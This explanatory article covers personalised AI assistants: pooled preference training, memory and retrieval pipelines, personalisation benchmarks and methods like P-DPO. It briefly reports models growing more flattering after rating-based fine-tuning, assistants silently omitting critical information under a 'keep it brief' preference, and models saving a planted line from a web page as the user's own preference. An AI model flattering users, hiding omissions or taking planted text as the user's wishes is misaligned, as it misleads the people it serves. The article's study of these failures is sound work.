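# Personalised AI assistants and users' control over what they are shown

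## What is a personalised assistant, and what could a user control?

A personalised AI assistant is a chatbot that changes its answers according to information about the person using it, so two people who type the same words can get different replies. The person may have supplied that information on purpose, or the system may have inferred it.

Suppose Priya and Tom each ask a personalised assistant, "My knee hurts when I run, what should I do?" Priya is a physiotherapist who once told her assistant to skip the basics. Tom is 58, is training for his first marathon, and has asked his assistant about chest pain, blood pressure and sleep over the past few months. Priya might get four short lines on training load and hip strength. Tom's answer might start with reassurance, explain the usual causes of runners' knee pain in everyday words, and list the signs that call for a doctor. The assistant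 might also recommend a strengthening plan to Priya and two weeks off running to Tom. Both answers could be right, but Tom can't easily tell whether the advice to stop running was based on facts about knees or on his earlier questions about his heart.

### The parts of a chatbot

The program that writes these answers is a language model, a very large set of learned numbers that takes in text and computes, piece by piece, what text should follow. The text it takes in is called the prompt. In a commercial product, the prompt includes a system prompt before the user's question. The system prompt contains instructions from the company running the product and sometimes facts about the user, and users normally do not see it. The context window is the most text the model can take in at one time. An earlier chat can affect a new answer only if some record of it is included in that window, or if developers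 have used it to train the model further.

This further training, on a smaller, chosen set of examples, is called fine-tuning. Much of it relies on preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same prompt and a record of which one a person preferred. In the most common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers use many of these pairs to train a reward model, a second program that predicts which answers people will like. They then adjust the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

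### Why one model may suit few people well

People disagree about what a good answer is, and the usual method pools their choices into a single score for each answer. Suppose Ana and Ben choose a direct answer over one that spells out the caveats, and Chloe chooses the one with caveats. Under the standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a person picks answer A over answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the answers' scores. To match two votes out of three, the direct answer must score higher by ln 2, or about 0.69.

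Fine-tuning then multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(βr), where β sets how hard the developers push towards high scores. If the model was originally equally likely to give either answer and β is 1, it gives the direct answer two times in three. If β is 5, the odds in favour of the direct answer rise to 2^5, or 32 to 1, and Chloe gets the answer she wanted about 3% of the time. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) set out both formulas in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* and warn that optimisation can magnify small errors in the scores in this way.

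The majority's favourite answer does not always win either. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that, under idealised conditions, standard preference learning ranks answers by Borda count, an old voting rule. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of beating another answer from the pool. Suppose Ana and Ben both rank four answers A, B, C, D, while Chloe ranks them B, C, D, A. Answer A beats each of the others two times in three, so its average is 0.67. Answer B beats A only one time in three but always beats C and D, so its average is 0.78. B therefore ranks first, although two of the three people prefer A. Halpern and colleagues describe the result as a preference for broad acceptability, which can favour bland answers over distinctive ones.

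A preference pair also doesn't record how much the choice matters to the person making it. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users come mostly from well-off families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less often, even though a student who needs the grant loses far more from this than each of the other users gains.

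In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) reproduced the problem on a small scale. They built a set of preferences over film reviews in which a majority favoured positive sentiment and a minority favoured brevity, then tuned GPT-2, a small early model, on the pooled preferences. The model learned to write very positive text but not to keep it short.

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, makes the strong claim that training on pooled preferences serves an "average user" who matches no real person. A software engineer fixing production code and a student learning about loops for the first time need different explanations, and so do a clinician and a patient. Someone whose preferences on formality, detail and style are all in the minority gets a model that suits them poorly on all three.

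Gârbacea's further claim that pooled training treats all requests alike goes too far. Engineers and students usually word their questions differently, and a model trained on pooled data can learn to answer each kind differently. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) make this point in *PRISM-X* about their own experiment, in which 530 people from 52 countries compared personalised and generic models. A model trained on everyone's pooled ratings did nearly as well as one fitted to each individual. Averaging is a flaw, but how serious it is depends on how much people's requests already reveal about what they want.

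### Personalisation, settings and guesses

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines personalisation as the process by which an AI system adapts its behaviour to information it has, or can infer, about an individual user. Customisation is narrower. Everyone who picks "concise" from a menu gets the same setting, and the system doesn't need to know anything about them. By contrast, if Priya writes that she is a physiotherapist, the system has to work out what a physiotherapist would want, and it may get this wrong. Free-text boxes such as ChatGPT's "custom instructions" make the distinction less clear, because people use them both to choose settings and to describe themselves.

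Personalisation is active when it uses what a person deliberately states or rates, and passive when it uses what the system infers from behaviour, history or demographics. If an assistant skips the basics because Priya asked it to, that is active personalisation. If it infers that Tom is anxious from his questions about chest pain, that is passive, even though he typed the questions himself, because he was trying to get an answer and not to describe his character.

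A stated preference such as "skip the basics" can be out of date or too broad, while an inferred trait such as "anxious" can be false from the start, and the user may never learn that the system holds it. Systems also infer preferences. The survey *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) distinguishes explicit from implicit preferences. It also distinguishes preferences about how a user communicates and reasons from preferences about which topics matter to them. A system could infer that Priya prefers short answers because she often cuts long ones off, and that she is interested in sports injuries from what she reads.

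Stated and inferred preferences often disagree. Kirk and colleagues had each participant talk to four models side by side, then asked them to rate each model and state the most they would pay for it. These two measures gave the same favourite 72% of the time. The study also recorded which model people spoke to first and how much they typed to each. The favourite suggested by this behaviour matched the one people explicitly judged best only about 30–39% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. These behavioural signals are crude and come from short sessions, and months of chat history might do better. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that a system can infer what people want simply from what they do.

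The same participants found active methods much more acceptable than passive ones, rating them 74.2 and 52.5 respectively on a 100-point scale that combined usefulness, comfort and sense of autonomy. They liked stated preferences and ratings best, and inferences from psychological characteristics or bodily responses least. Chat history fell in between. Participants found it useful but rated it lower on autonomy.

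### Four things to control

A user who wants a say over all this could want control of any of four things:

- the data the system keeps, such as chats, uploaded files, ratings and saved notes
- the inferences it draws from that data, such as "worries about his health"
- the use of data and inferences in a particular answer (Tom may want his age to count when he asks about pensions and not when he asks for a film)
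- the goal the system pursues, meaning what its design and training reward, which could be accuracy, high ratings, long conversations or sales.

Data and inferences are easy to confuse because products often store them together. Akbulut and colleagues gave 992 people an intake survey and, for one group, had Gemini 3.1 Pro turn the responses into a written persona, which they added to the chatbot's system prompt. A participant's score on a psychological scale called "need for cognition" became "likes mental challenges", which is the model's interpretation of the data the participant supplied. In *A Durable Synthesis of You*, an essay on how companies market chatbot memory, Gaertner (2026) argues that stored memories generally consist more of a system's interpretations than of what users said.

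Suppose Tom deletes the chat about chest pain. He has controlled the data, but a note the system compiled from that chat and a dozen others, "anxious about health, prefers caution", may remain. If he finds and deletes the note too, the model can still make a similar guess the next time he mentions that he is 58 and new to running. He also can't find out by deleting anything whether the note led to the advice to rest his knee.

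Tom has even less control over the assistant's goal. If developers trained the model on people's ratings, and people rated soothing answers higher, the model will tend to soothe Tom even if it has stored nothing about him. Kirk and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ratings made their models more flattering.

### From the filter bubble to chatbot memory

These questions first arose over recommender systems, the programs that choose which products, videos or posts to show each user. In 1995 the technologist Nicholas Negroponte looked forward to a "daily me", a newspaper that software would assemble for a single reader. By 2011 the writer Eli Pariser was warning that such personalisation could put each person in a "filter bubble", a private set of information in which they seldom meet an opposing view.

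*Should we worry about filter bubbles?* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, Trilling and colleagues, 2016) reviewed the research and found little evidence at the time to justify the worry. It separated self-selected personalisation, where people choose what they receive, from pre-selected personalisation, where an algorithm chooses for them, often without their knowledge. This is close to the distinction between active and passive. The evidence was limited partly because few news sites yet personalised their pages and nobody had comprehensively studied the effects of pre-selection.

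Later experiments mostly contradict the strong form of the claim. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments in which 8,883 people used a copy of YouTube's interface. In three of them, some participants got recommendations that mostly matched the political side of the video they had just watched, while others got an even mix. The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but had no detectable polarising effect on their attitudes. But each session lasted 15 to 30 minutes, and the researchers do not rule out effects from long exposure or on small vulnerable groups.

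*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer test. In the summer of 2023, the researchers paid US users of the social network X to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one, and 4,965 people finished. Users who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one shifted towards conservative positions by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index of policy and news attitudes, but did not become more hostile to the other party. Users who moved the other way showed no comparable change. The researchers attribute part of this difference to the algorithm leading users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off.

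This is weak support for the filter bubble, because the algorithm promoted conservative content overall, and that may explain the shift better than any tailoring to individual users. The finding matters more for the question of control, because an off switch stops future selection but may not undo what earlier selection has already changed.

Findings about feeds apply only loosely to chatbots. A feed picks from posts that other people can also find, while a chatbot writes new text for each user, and what it leaves out (selective emphasis) is harder to notice. Chatbots have also quickly acquired long histories of their users. On 10 April 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT could draw on all of a user's past chats (quoted in Willison, 2025). Paying users got the feature first, and free users began getting it that June.

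Gaertner reports that in March 2026 Google launched a tool for moving memories from other companies' assistants into its own, Gemini. In June, OpenAI upgraded ChatGPT's memory again, according to *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* (Bonifacic, 2026). *You can now see and edit what Google Gemini remembers about you* (Campbell, 2026) reports that by November Gemini users could read and correct what the assistant had stored about them.

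## How does an assistant use what it is told and remembers?

An assistant can adapt to a person without changing the model's weights, which are the numbers it has learned. The text in the prompt affects the answer, so a product can personalise the answer by adding text about the user to the prompt. Companies do this in four main ways, which they often combine.

Custom instructions are text that the user writes once and the product adds to every prompt. A user profile is a short description of the person, written by the user, the company or another model. Document retrieval searches the user's files and adds only the passages that seem relevant to the question. Memory does something similar with past conversations, but the system must first decide what to keep from them.

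Instructions and profiles are always in the prompt, which is useful, but they are there even when they don't fit the question. Someone who writes "keep it brief" may be thinking of recipes, but the instruction also applies when they ask whether two medicines are safe together. According to *Remembered as Brief* (2026), stored preferences like this can make an assistant leave out critical information, usually with no sign to the user that anything is missing.

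### Finding a passage in a document

A user's files are often too long to fit in the prompt, or too expensive to process for every question, so a retrieval system prepares them in advance. It splits each document into chunks, often a few hundred words long and slightly overlapping, so that the split doesn't separate a sentence from the one it depends on. A program called an embedding model then turns each chunk into a list of several hundred numbers or more, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. The system stores these lists in an index.

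When the user asks a question, the same program converts it into a list of numbers, and the system compares that list with those of the chunks. The usual measure is cosine similarity, a·b / (|a||b|), where a and b are the two lists. It is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. With lists of two numbers, a question at (0.8, 0.6) and a chunk at (0.6, 0.8) have a similarity of 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, while a chunk at (−0.6, 0.8) scores 0. The system copies the highest-scoring chunks, perhaps five, into the prompt as ordinary text. Many systems also search by keyword, which works better for names and part numbers.

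An assistant that searches documents for relevant passages can give a wrong answer even when every passage it finds is accurate. For example, an insurance policy might list water damage as covered on page 2 and exclude floods on page 30. If the search finds only page 2, the assistant can quote the policy correctly and still give the wrong answer about flood damage.

Learning what a person wants is different from looking up a policy's terms, which are written down, and where a question about floods probably shares words with the clause on floods. People often never state their preferences, they change their minds, and a preference may share no words with the question it bears on. A file on someone's computer also may not express their own wishes. *Remembered as Brief* tested five models on pages containing a planted line that looked like a preference, and two of them saved it as the user's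 own every time.

### From a conversation to a stored note

The simplest form of memory is to put the whole chat history in the prompt. That becomes slow and expensive as the history grows, so most memory systems save short notes instead and retrieve a few for each question.

To decide what to save, the system has a language model read each chat and extract facts about the user. *Learning User-Aware Recall* (2026), for example, instructs the model to record one fact per entry in the speaker's exact words, replace words like "yesterday" with dates, and label anything speculative.

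Memory systems miss many of the facts they should save. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) tested several systems on simulated conversations with 20 invented users. In the shorter version of the test, the five systems whose notes the researchers could inspect saved between 15% and 74% of the facts they should have. Some notes were also wrong. One user said that a new fascination with parrots had made them reconsider their old dislike, and the system saved "dislikes parrots". MemOS had the best score, but some of its developers co-wrote the study.

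Whether an assistant remembers a fact depends a lot on how the user mentions it. Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026) found in *Know It, Act on It* that Mem0, a widely used memory system, could later recall 98% of preferences that users had stated outright but only 31% of those they had mentioned in passing. Systems can also turn a single remark into a general rule. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) looked at chats in which an arrangement was proposed but the user did not take it up. The system LangMem kept notes from these chats, and 77% of them recorded the proposal as a general preference.

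Many systems then summarise what they have been told. *Scalaris* (2026) describes one that keeps a summary of up to 250 characters for each person, place or thing mentioned, and *Reglos* (2026) describes one that rewrites the user's profile every night from the facts that are still current. Summaries save space but lose detail. *Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) traced individual facts from chats into the notes that different systems made. One system, Memory-R2, kept 73% of them intact, lost part of another 15%, and lost most or all of the rest. *FinPerMA* (2026) measured how much of the benefit of having the full history each method recovered. Searching the original text recovered about 88%, and systems built on summaries or profiles recovered 54–79%.

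The system then stores each note, usually with its embedding and a date. *Scalaris* also keeps the user's original message next to each note, so a doubtful note can be checked against it. The system in *Thinking Ahead* (2026) keeps its chat logs too but searches only the extracted facts, so it can't find anything the extraction step missed.

### Retrieval, with an example

Most systems find notes for a new question with the same similarity search they use for documents. Suppose Tom, the 58-year-old runner, asks, "What can I take for a sore knee after a long run?" His assistant has stored five facts and retrieves the two that score highest. The figures here are invented.

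| Stored fact | Similarity to the question | Retrieved? |
|---|---|---|
| Had knee pain after running hills in May | 0.81 | Yes |
| Is training for his first marathon | 0.66 | Yes |
| Is 58 years old | 0.31 | No |
| Takes warfarin to prevent blood clots | 0.24 | No |
| Likes film comedies | 0.06 | No |

Tom has also written a custom instruction, which goes in regardless of its score. The assembled prompt might read:

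> Answer the user's question. Use the notes below if they are relevant.
>
> The user's instructions: Explain things in everyday words.
>
> Notes from past conversations: Had knee pain after running hills in May. Is training for his first marathon.
>
> Question: What can I take for a sore knee after a long run?

A model could reasonably suggest ibuprofen for a sore knee, but ibuprofen taken with warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding. The assistant had a correct note about the user's warfarin but didn't retrieve it, because a blood thinner has little connection to a sore knee unless painkillers are being considered.

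Retrieving four notes instead of two would have solved the problem here. But with 500 notes in the store, the note about warfarin might rank 80th. The system in *Reglos* searches in six ways at once, including by keyword, by links between people and things, and by the time and place the question mentions. Another option is to put medical facts in a profile that goes into every prompt, but then Tom's health may influence answers that have nothing to do with it.

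The saving step can also make retrieval harder. In a study by He and colleagues, some facts had survived in the notes but were hard to find because the system had split them up, mixed them with unrelated material or reworded them.

Even when the right note reaches the prompt, the model may not act on it. Feng and colleagues give the example of an assistant that learns of a peanut allergy while polishing an email and later recommends pad thai with crushed peanuts. They tested 16 systems on 1,000 preferences of invented users. They asked about each preference directly, then separately set a task where that preference should matter. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, acted on only 16% of the preferences it could recall. Adding Mem0 raised this to 55%, and the best performer, Claude Sonnet 4.6, acted on about two thirds. The systems did worst on preferences about health and therapy.

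### Updating and deleting

An assistant has to reconcile new facts with old ones. *Generation-Based and Emotion-Reflected Memory Update* (2026) describes a simple procedure in which a model compares each old sentence with each new one. The model removes duplicates, replaces an old sentence that a new one contradicts, keeps both if they are unrelated, and deletes both if neither is worth remembering. In the shorter test by Chen and colleagues, MemOS made 62% of the updates it should have, and the other systems made between 5% and 47%. In nearly all the failures, the system made no update, mainly because it had not saved the old fact.

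When a user asks the *Reglos* system to forget something, it marks the matching facts as expired. It also stores the request and later shows it to the model with a rule never to rely on it, so forgetting depends partly on the model following an instruction. Users can also inspect, correct and delete memories in the app, and they can undo these changes, so the system presumably keeps a deleted memory for at least a while.

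### What the benchmarks measure

Early tests of personalisation gave the model a ready-made profile. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) describes the 2024 benchmark LaMP and its successor LongLaMP as tests of whether a model can use a profile to classify text and to write at length. *Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) objects that such short tests are more like following an instruction than getting to know someone over many conversations.

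Newer benchmarks use long simulated histories, and systems have nearly solved the benchmarks that ask mainly for facts. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) reports 95.6% on LongMemEval, a set of 500 questions about past chats. Scores are much lower when the assistant has to use what it knows about a person.

The 2025 benchmark PersonaMem-v2 simulates users who reveal most of their preferences while asking for help with something else. One user asks for help with an email that mentions frequent sneezing and a meeting at a tea house instead of the park. A good assistant would later take the likely pollen allergy into account. In October 2026, He and colleagues tested three models on a fifth of the benchmark, with another model judging the answers. The table shows the percentage of answers judged correct.

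| Model | No history | Full history | Text retrieved from the history | 11 memory systems (lowest–highest) | Only the relevant text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna (low setting) | 28.5 | 43.6 | 48.4 | 38.2–45.9 | 69.7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 25.6 | 45.4 | 48.7 | 38.7–50.2 | 72.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 20.9 | 30.1 | 36.2 | 31.3–38.2 | 58.7 |

With GPT-5.6 Luna, plain retrieval from the original chats beat all 11 memory systems. Perfect retrieval would have added about 21 points, but the model would still have got three answers in ten wrong. None of the three models was among the strongest available at the time, and stronger ones may make better use of the same text.

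Guo and colleagues published the RealPref benchmark in March 2026 and later revised it. It has 100 invented users with 13 preferences each. Ten of the 13 appear in the user's chats, and the model has to work out the other three from them. For example, someone who buys eco-friendly cosmetics may want eco-friendly cleaning products too. The researchers wrote each of the ten preferences in four ways, from a direct statement to hints spread over several chats, and placed them in chat histories of up to 247,000 tokens, the word pieces that models process. They tested seven models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and had Claude Sonnet 4 score the written answers from 1 to 5.

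GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini did best, but their scores fell with longer histories and less direct wording. On true-or-false questions about preferences that users had only hinted at, GPT-5 mini got 81.5% right and DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 67.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. *LifeSim* (2026) similarly found that models were more than 20 points worse at recognising what users implied than what they said.

RealPref also shows why multiple-choice scores should be interpreted cautiously. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered 56% of the four-option questions correctly without seeing any history, probably because the correct answer often stood out from the others.

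Summaries did better here than in the PersonaMem-v2 results. In a small extra test with Qwen3-235B, Guo and colleagues scored how well the model's answers showed awareness of the user's preferences. With plain retrieval, the score was 4.45 for preferences stated directly and 3.70 for those hinted at over several chats. With Mem0, which takes notes as it goes, the scores were 4.48 and 4.29. This may be because no single passage contains a hinted preference, but a system that takes notes can put the hints together. However, the test covered only one memory system, and the model also had the full history in its prompt. The simplest improvement in the study was to add one sentence reminding the model to recall the user's preferences. For the GPT-5 models, this worked about as well as retrieval on histories of 142,000 tokens.

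### Preferences that expire or depend on the situation

When people's lives change, they don't usually tell their assistant which of its notes are out of date. In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) describe a user who cycles to work and, months later, mentions a broken leg. The new message doesn't refer to cycling, but it should affect the next commuting plan. They wrote 400 cases of this sort and tested each in three ways: asking directly whether the old fact still held, making a request that wrongly assumed it did, and making an ordinary request that depended on the change.

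The best existing model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 55.2% right overall. For knock-on changes like the broken leg, it identified the problem 69% of the time when asked directly, but flagged it only 14% of the time when the request assumed that the old fact was still true.

Memory systems often keep both the old and new versions of a fact. When new information arrived, the LightMem system had the outdated note among its three closest matches in 60.5% of cases, but it flagged only 3.3% of those notes for updating. Chao and colleagues built a prototype that resolves such conflicts when saving new information and marks old notes as stale. It raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. Most of the gain came from direct questions and false assumptions, though, and on ordinary requests GPT-4o-mini with the prototype still did worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro without it.

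*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on simulated six-month histories in which a life event changes what the user wants. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, chose the right reply from five options 52.8% of the time. Scores are low partly because the test kept only questions that five models, including some of the 25, had all got wrong without the history. All 25 models did worse on changed preferences than on stable ones, but by only 2.7 points on average. When they were wrong, they picked the outdated preference 29.2% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly across the four wrong options. Outdated preferences therefore cause some errors, but they matter much less than the general difficulty of working out what the user wants.

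Even a current preference does not always apply. In *PairPref*, one user drinks only hand-poured single-origin coffee and asks what to order at a market. In one version they have plenty of credit, and in the other they can afford only coffee from the urn. In the second version, Claude Opus 5 told the user to skip the urn and go to another shop later. Lu and colleagues tested eight models on 1,227 such pairs in September 2026. The models answered both versions suitably in 4–18% of pairs, and relied on the preference in both answers in 71–92%.

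The models did much better when choosing from four written replies, where Claude Opus 5 got both versions right 66% of the time. They can often identify when a preference doesn't apply, but they use it anyway when writing their own answers. A stricter instruction helped a little, raising GPT-6 Astra's score from 18% to 27%. The scoring may be somewhat harsh, because the researchers excluded answers that gave one option for each situation, and users might find those helpful.

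### When asking is better than guessing

An assistant that isn't sure about a preference can ask. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) starts from the idea that a question's value is how much its answer improves the result. In the simplest case, let p be the probability that the assistant's best guess is wrong, L the harm from a wrong guess, and c the time and annoyance of asking. If the user's reply would resolve the uncertainty, asking is worthwhile when pL is greater than c.

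To use invented numbers again, suppose there is a 10% chance that Tom's warfarin note is out of date, the loss from a mistake about it is 1,000 and the loss from asking a question is 1. Then pL is 100, and the assistant should ask whether he still takes it. If there is a 40% chance that he no longer likes comedies and the loss from a bad film suggestion is 2, pL is 0.8 and the assistant should suggest a film without asking.

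Under OpenAI's similar guidelines for its models, quoted in *SpecEval* (2025), the assistant should normally attempt an answer and say what further information would improve it, unless the request is too unclear or the consequences of a wrong assumption would be too serious.

Li and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for asking the user. They gave GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon only the relevant conversations, and neither did better than with the full history. Adding one sentence in which the user said what had changed raised their scores by 22 and 11 points, respectively.

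The same researchers also followed 160 real people for 13 weeks, recording their preferences before and after events they had planned. Only 17.5% of the events were followed by large shifts in several related preferences. An assistant that assumed a new job or hobby had changed what someone wanted would therefore usually be wrong, though it would sometimes miss a real change if it never assumed this. A person's behaviour may not show whether their preferences have changed either, since Kirk and colleagues found that simple behavioural signals were a poor guide to which model people preferred.

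The right question depends on what the assistant doesn't know. *Vision* (2026), which is about assistants that act unprompted, gives the example of window blinds. If the assistant knows nothing about the person, it could ask whether they usually want the blinds closed when the sun reaches their desk. If it already knows they want this when working at the screen, it could ask whether they are working there now. Users could also limit how many questions the assistant asks, or name situations in which it must not interrupt.

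## How can a model be trained or steered towards one person?

A prompt can only include preferences that a person has put into words or that another program has written down about them, and some preferences are never recorded in either way. Chloe, who chose the answer with caveats when Ana and Ben chose the direct one, may not think of herself as someone who likes caveats, but a few dozen such choices would reveal it. Developers can use these choices to train the model or to build a separate program that scores answers on her behalf. They can also adjust the model's internal calculations while it writes, without retraining it.

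### Training on preference pairs

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced a method of the same name, usually shortened to DPO. It trains a model on preference pairs directly, with no separate reward model. For each pair it computes a loss, a number that training tries to reduce:

> loss = −log σ( β × [ log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ] )

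- x is the prompt, y_w is the answer the person preferred (the winner) and y_l is the other one (the loser).
- π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y to prompt x.
- π_ref(y|x) is the same probability for the reference model, a frozen copy from before this training.
- σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns a difference in scores into a probability, as in the Bradley–Terry model.
- β controls how closely the model must stay to the frozen copy. A larger β keeps it closer, which is the reverse of the β in Halpern and colleagues' formula.

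The logarithms are natural. The log-ratio gap, in square brackets, measures how far training has shifted the odds towards the winner. Before training, the gap is 0 and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. If training makes the winner more likely relative to the loser, the gap becomes positive and the loss falls.

DPO does not need a reward model because the model's own probabilities can serve as the scores. In the usual method, the ideal model multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score, and then rescales the results to add up to one. Solving for r shows that an answer's score equals β times the log of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its original probability, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one answer's score is subtracted from the other's.

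Ordinary DPO ignores who made each choice. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, changed this with personalised DPO, or P-DPO. Their model takes in a user embedding along with the prompt, and each preference pair counts twice:

> total loss = α × (loss with the user's own embedding) + (1 − α) × (loss with a generic embedding)

The model uses a generic embedding for people it has no ratings from. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between fitting people who have given ratings and serving those who haven't.

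In one version of the method, user i's embedding is e_i = V·w_i, where V is a table of vectors (lists of numbers) learned from all users and shared between them, and w_i is a short list of weights for that user. Suppose V holds two vectors, (2, 0) and (0, 4), and Chloe's weights are 0.75 and 0.25. Her embedding is then 0.75 × (2, 0) + 0.25 × (0, 4) = (1.5, 1). Real embeddings are much longer. In several of the experiments, each took up the space of ten word pieces in front of the prompt. If a user has also written a description of themselves, the model gets that text too.

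### One preference pair, step by step

Suppose Chloe again prefers the answer with caveats, and that β is 0.1 and α is 0.5. The gaps in this example are invented.

| | Log-ratio gap | β × gap | σ(β × gap) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With Chloe's embedding | 3 | 0.3 | 0.574 | 0.554 |
| With the generic embedding | −1 | −0.1 | 0.475 | 0.744 |

The total loss is 0.5 × 0.554 + 0.5 × 0.744 = 0.649.

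With Chloe's embedding, the gap of 3 means that training has already multiplied the odds in favour of the caveats by e^3, or about 20. With the generic embedding, training has reduced those odds to about 37% (e^−1) of what they were, because Ana, Ben and others like them keep choosing direct answers.

The next training step makes the answer with caveats more likely and the direct answer less likely under both embeddings. The strength of each push depends on 1 − σ(β × gap), which is 0.426 with Chloe's embedding and 0.525 with the generic one. The push is therefore about 23% stronger with the generic embedding, where the model currently ranks the two answers in the wrong order. Ana and Ben's choices push the generic embedding's ranking the other way, so it ends up near the majority view. Only Chloe's own choices adjust her weights, but they also change the shared vectors in V and the model's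 own weights, which matters if she later wants her data removed.

### What the P-DPO experiments found

Li and colleagues first tested the method on simulated preferences for summary length. Seven of the ten simulated raters always preferred the longer of two summaries, and three always preferred the shorter. The model learned to distinguish the two groups from their choices alone, and it produced empty summaries for the three who preferred shorter ones. Li and colleagues count this as ideal behaviour, since no summary is shorter than an empty one. It is also consistent with the training loss, which keeps falling as the gap between the chosen and rejected summaries grows. But a real person who picks the shorter of two summaries still wants a summary, and a preference pair doesn't record how far to go in the direction they chose.

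In another test, GPT-4 made choices for six simulated users, each with one preference, such as for concise or unfriendly answers. P-DPO won 70% of comparisons against its base model, Tulu-7B, when the base model's prompt stated the preference. This suggests that examples can sometimes teach a small model more than a description does, although GPT-4 also judged the results.

The most realistic test used PRISM, a dataset of ratings from 1,500 people in 75 countries. Three versions of P-DPO won 62–66% of comparisons with a model that had ordinary DPO training and the same written information about each user. GPT-4o judged the answers by playing the user, and a tie counted as a win for both sides. These comparisons covered only 76 exchanges from 20 people. A version without the written information won 51% on those exchanges but 65% on a larger set from 70 people, so the size of the advantage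 is uncertain. Kirk and colleagues' test with real users found only a small advantage.

### Reward models with shared components

With P-DPO, a newcomer who has rated nothing gets the generic embedding. Personalised reward models deal with newcomers more easily. They leave the chatbot alone and predict how much a particular person would like each answer. Most of them do this with a small set of shared scoring functions, which everyone has in common, and a list of weights for each user:

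> score for user u = w_1 × φ_1(answer) + w_2 × φ_2(answer) + …

Suppose φ_1 rewards brevity and φ_2 rewards reassurance. A short answer about knee pain scores 2 on φ_1 and 0 on φ_2, and a longer, gentler one scores 0 and 2. If Priya's weights are 0.8 and 0.2, her totals are 1.6 for the short answer and 0.4 for the long one, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives a 77% chance that she prefers the short one. If Tom's weights are 0.3 and 0.7, his totals are 0.6 and 1.4, and the chance that he prefers the short one is 31%.

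A model can be personalised without anyone deciding in advance to measure particular traits, such as brevity and reassurance. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) compares the problem to filling in a huge table with a row for each user and a column for each possible answer. Almost every cell is empty, but if people's tastes follow a few common patterns, a program can find the patterns and weights that best explain the filled cells and use them to predict the rest, as film recommenders have long done.

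A few components may be enough. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) found little benefit from using more than six when they had 40 choices from each user. They had GPT-4 name each component based on its highest- and lowest-scoring answers, which produced labels such as "Informal vs. Formal". However, most of their training data came from language models simulating users.

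### Placing a new user

When someone new arrives, the system keeps the components fixed and estimates only that person's weights, so it needs far fewer ratings than training a model from scratch would. Choosing the questions carefully also helps. If someone's choices have already shown that they like reassurance, asking about it again adds little information. The method used by Shenfeld and colleagues therefore creates the pair of answers for which the person's choice is hardest to predict. Fifteen pairs chosen this way provided as much information as more than 40 random ones.

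The researchers then tested the method on 28 volunteers, who each chose between two answers 30 times. The system learned from the first 15 choices and was tested on the last 15, but the volunteers didn't know this. They preferred the personalised answer to GPT-4o's standard one 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%. This is better evidence than using a language model to judge the answers, although the sample was small and GPT-4o is an old model.

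Another approach predicts a new user's preferences from those that usually go together. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) gives the example that people who want detailed explanations often like worked examples too. The system learns such links from other people's complete profiles, then asks a new user a few questions and predicts the preferences it didn't ask about. Its predictions matched users' preferences 80.8% of the time, compared with 68.5% for a system that learned what to ask by trial and error. The preferences it didn't ask about are still guesses based on other people, even though the conversation feels actively personalised.

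### When there are too few ratings

A single choice can have many explanations. If Tom prefers a long, gentle, formal answer to a short, blunt, chatty one, he may care about any of those differences, and the system could give weight to the wrong one. A method can also fit the people in its training data but predict poorly for newcomers. When Bose and colleagues tested a method named PAL on PRISM, it predicted 70.8% of the choices of people in its training data but only 59.0% of newcomers' choices, where guessing would get 50%.

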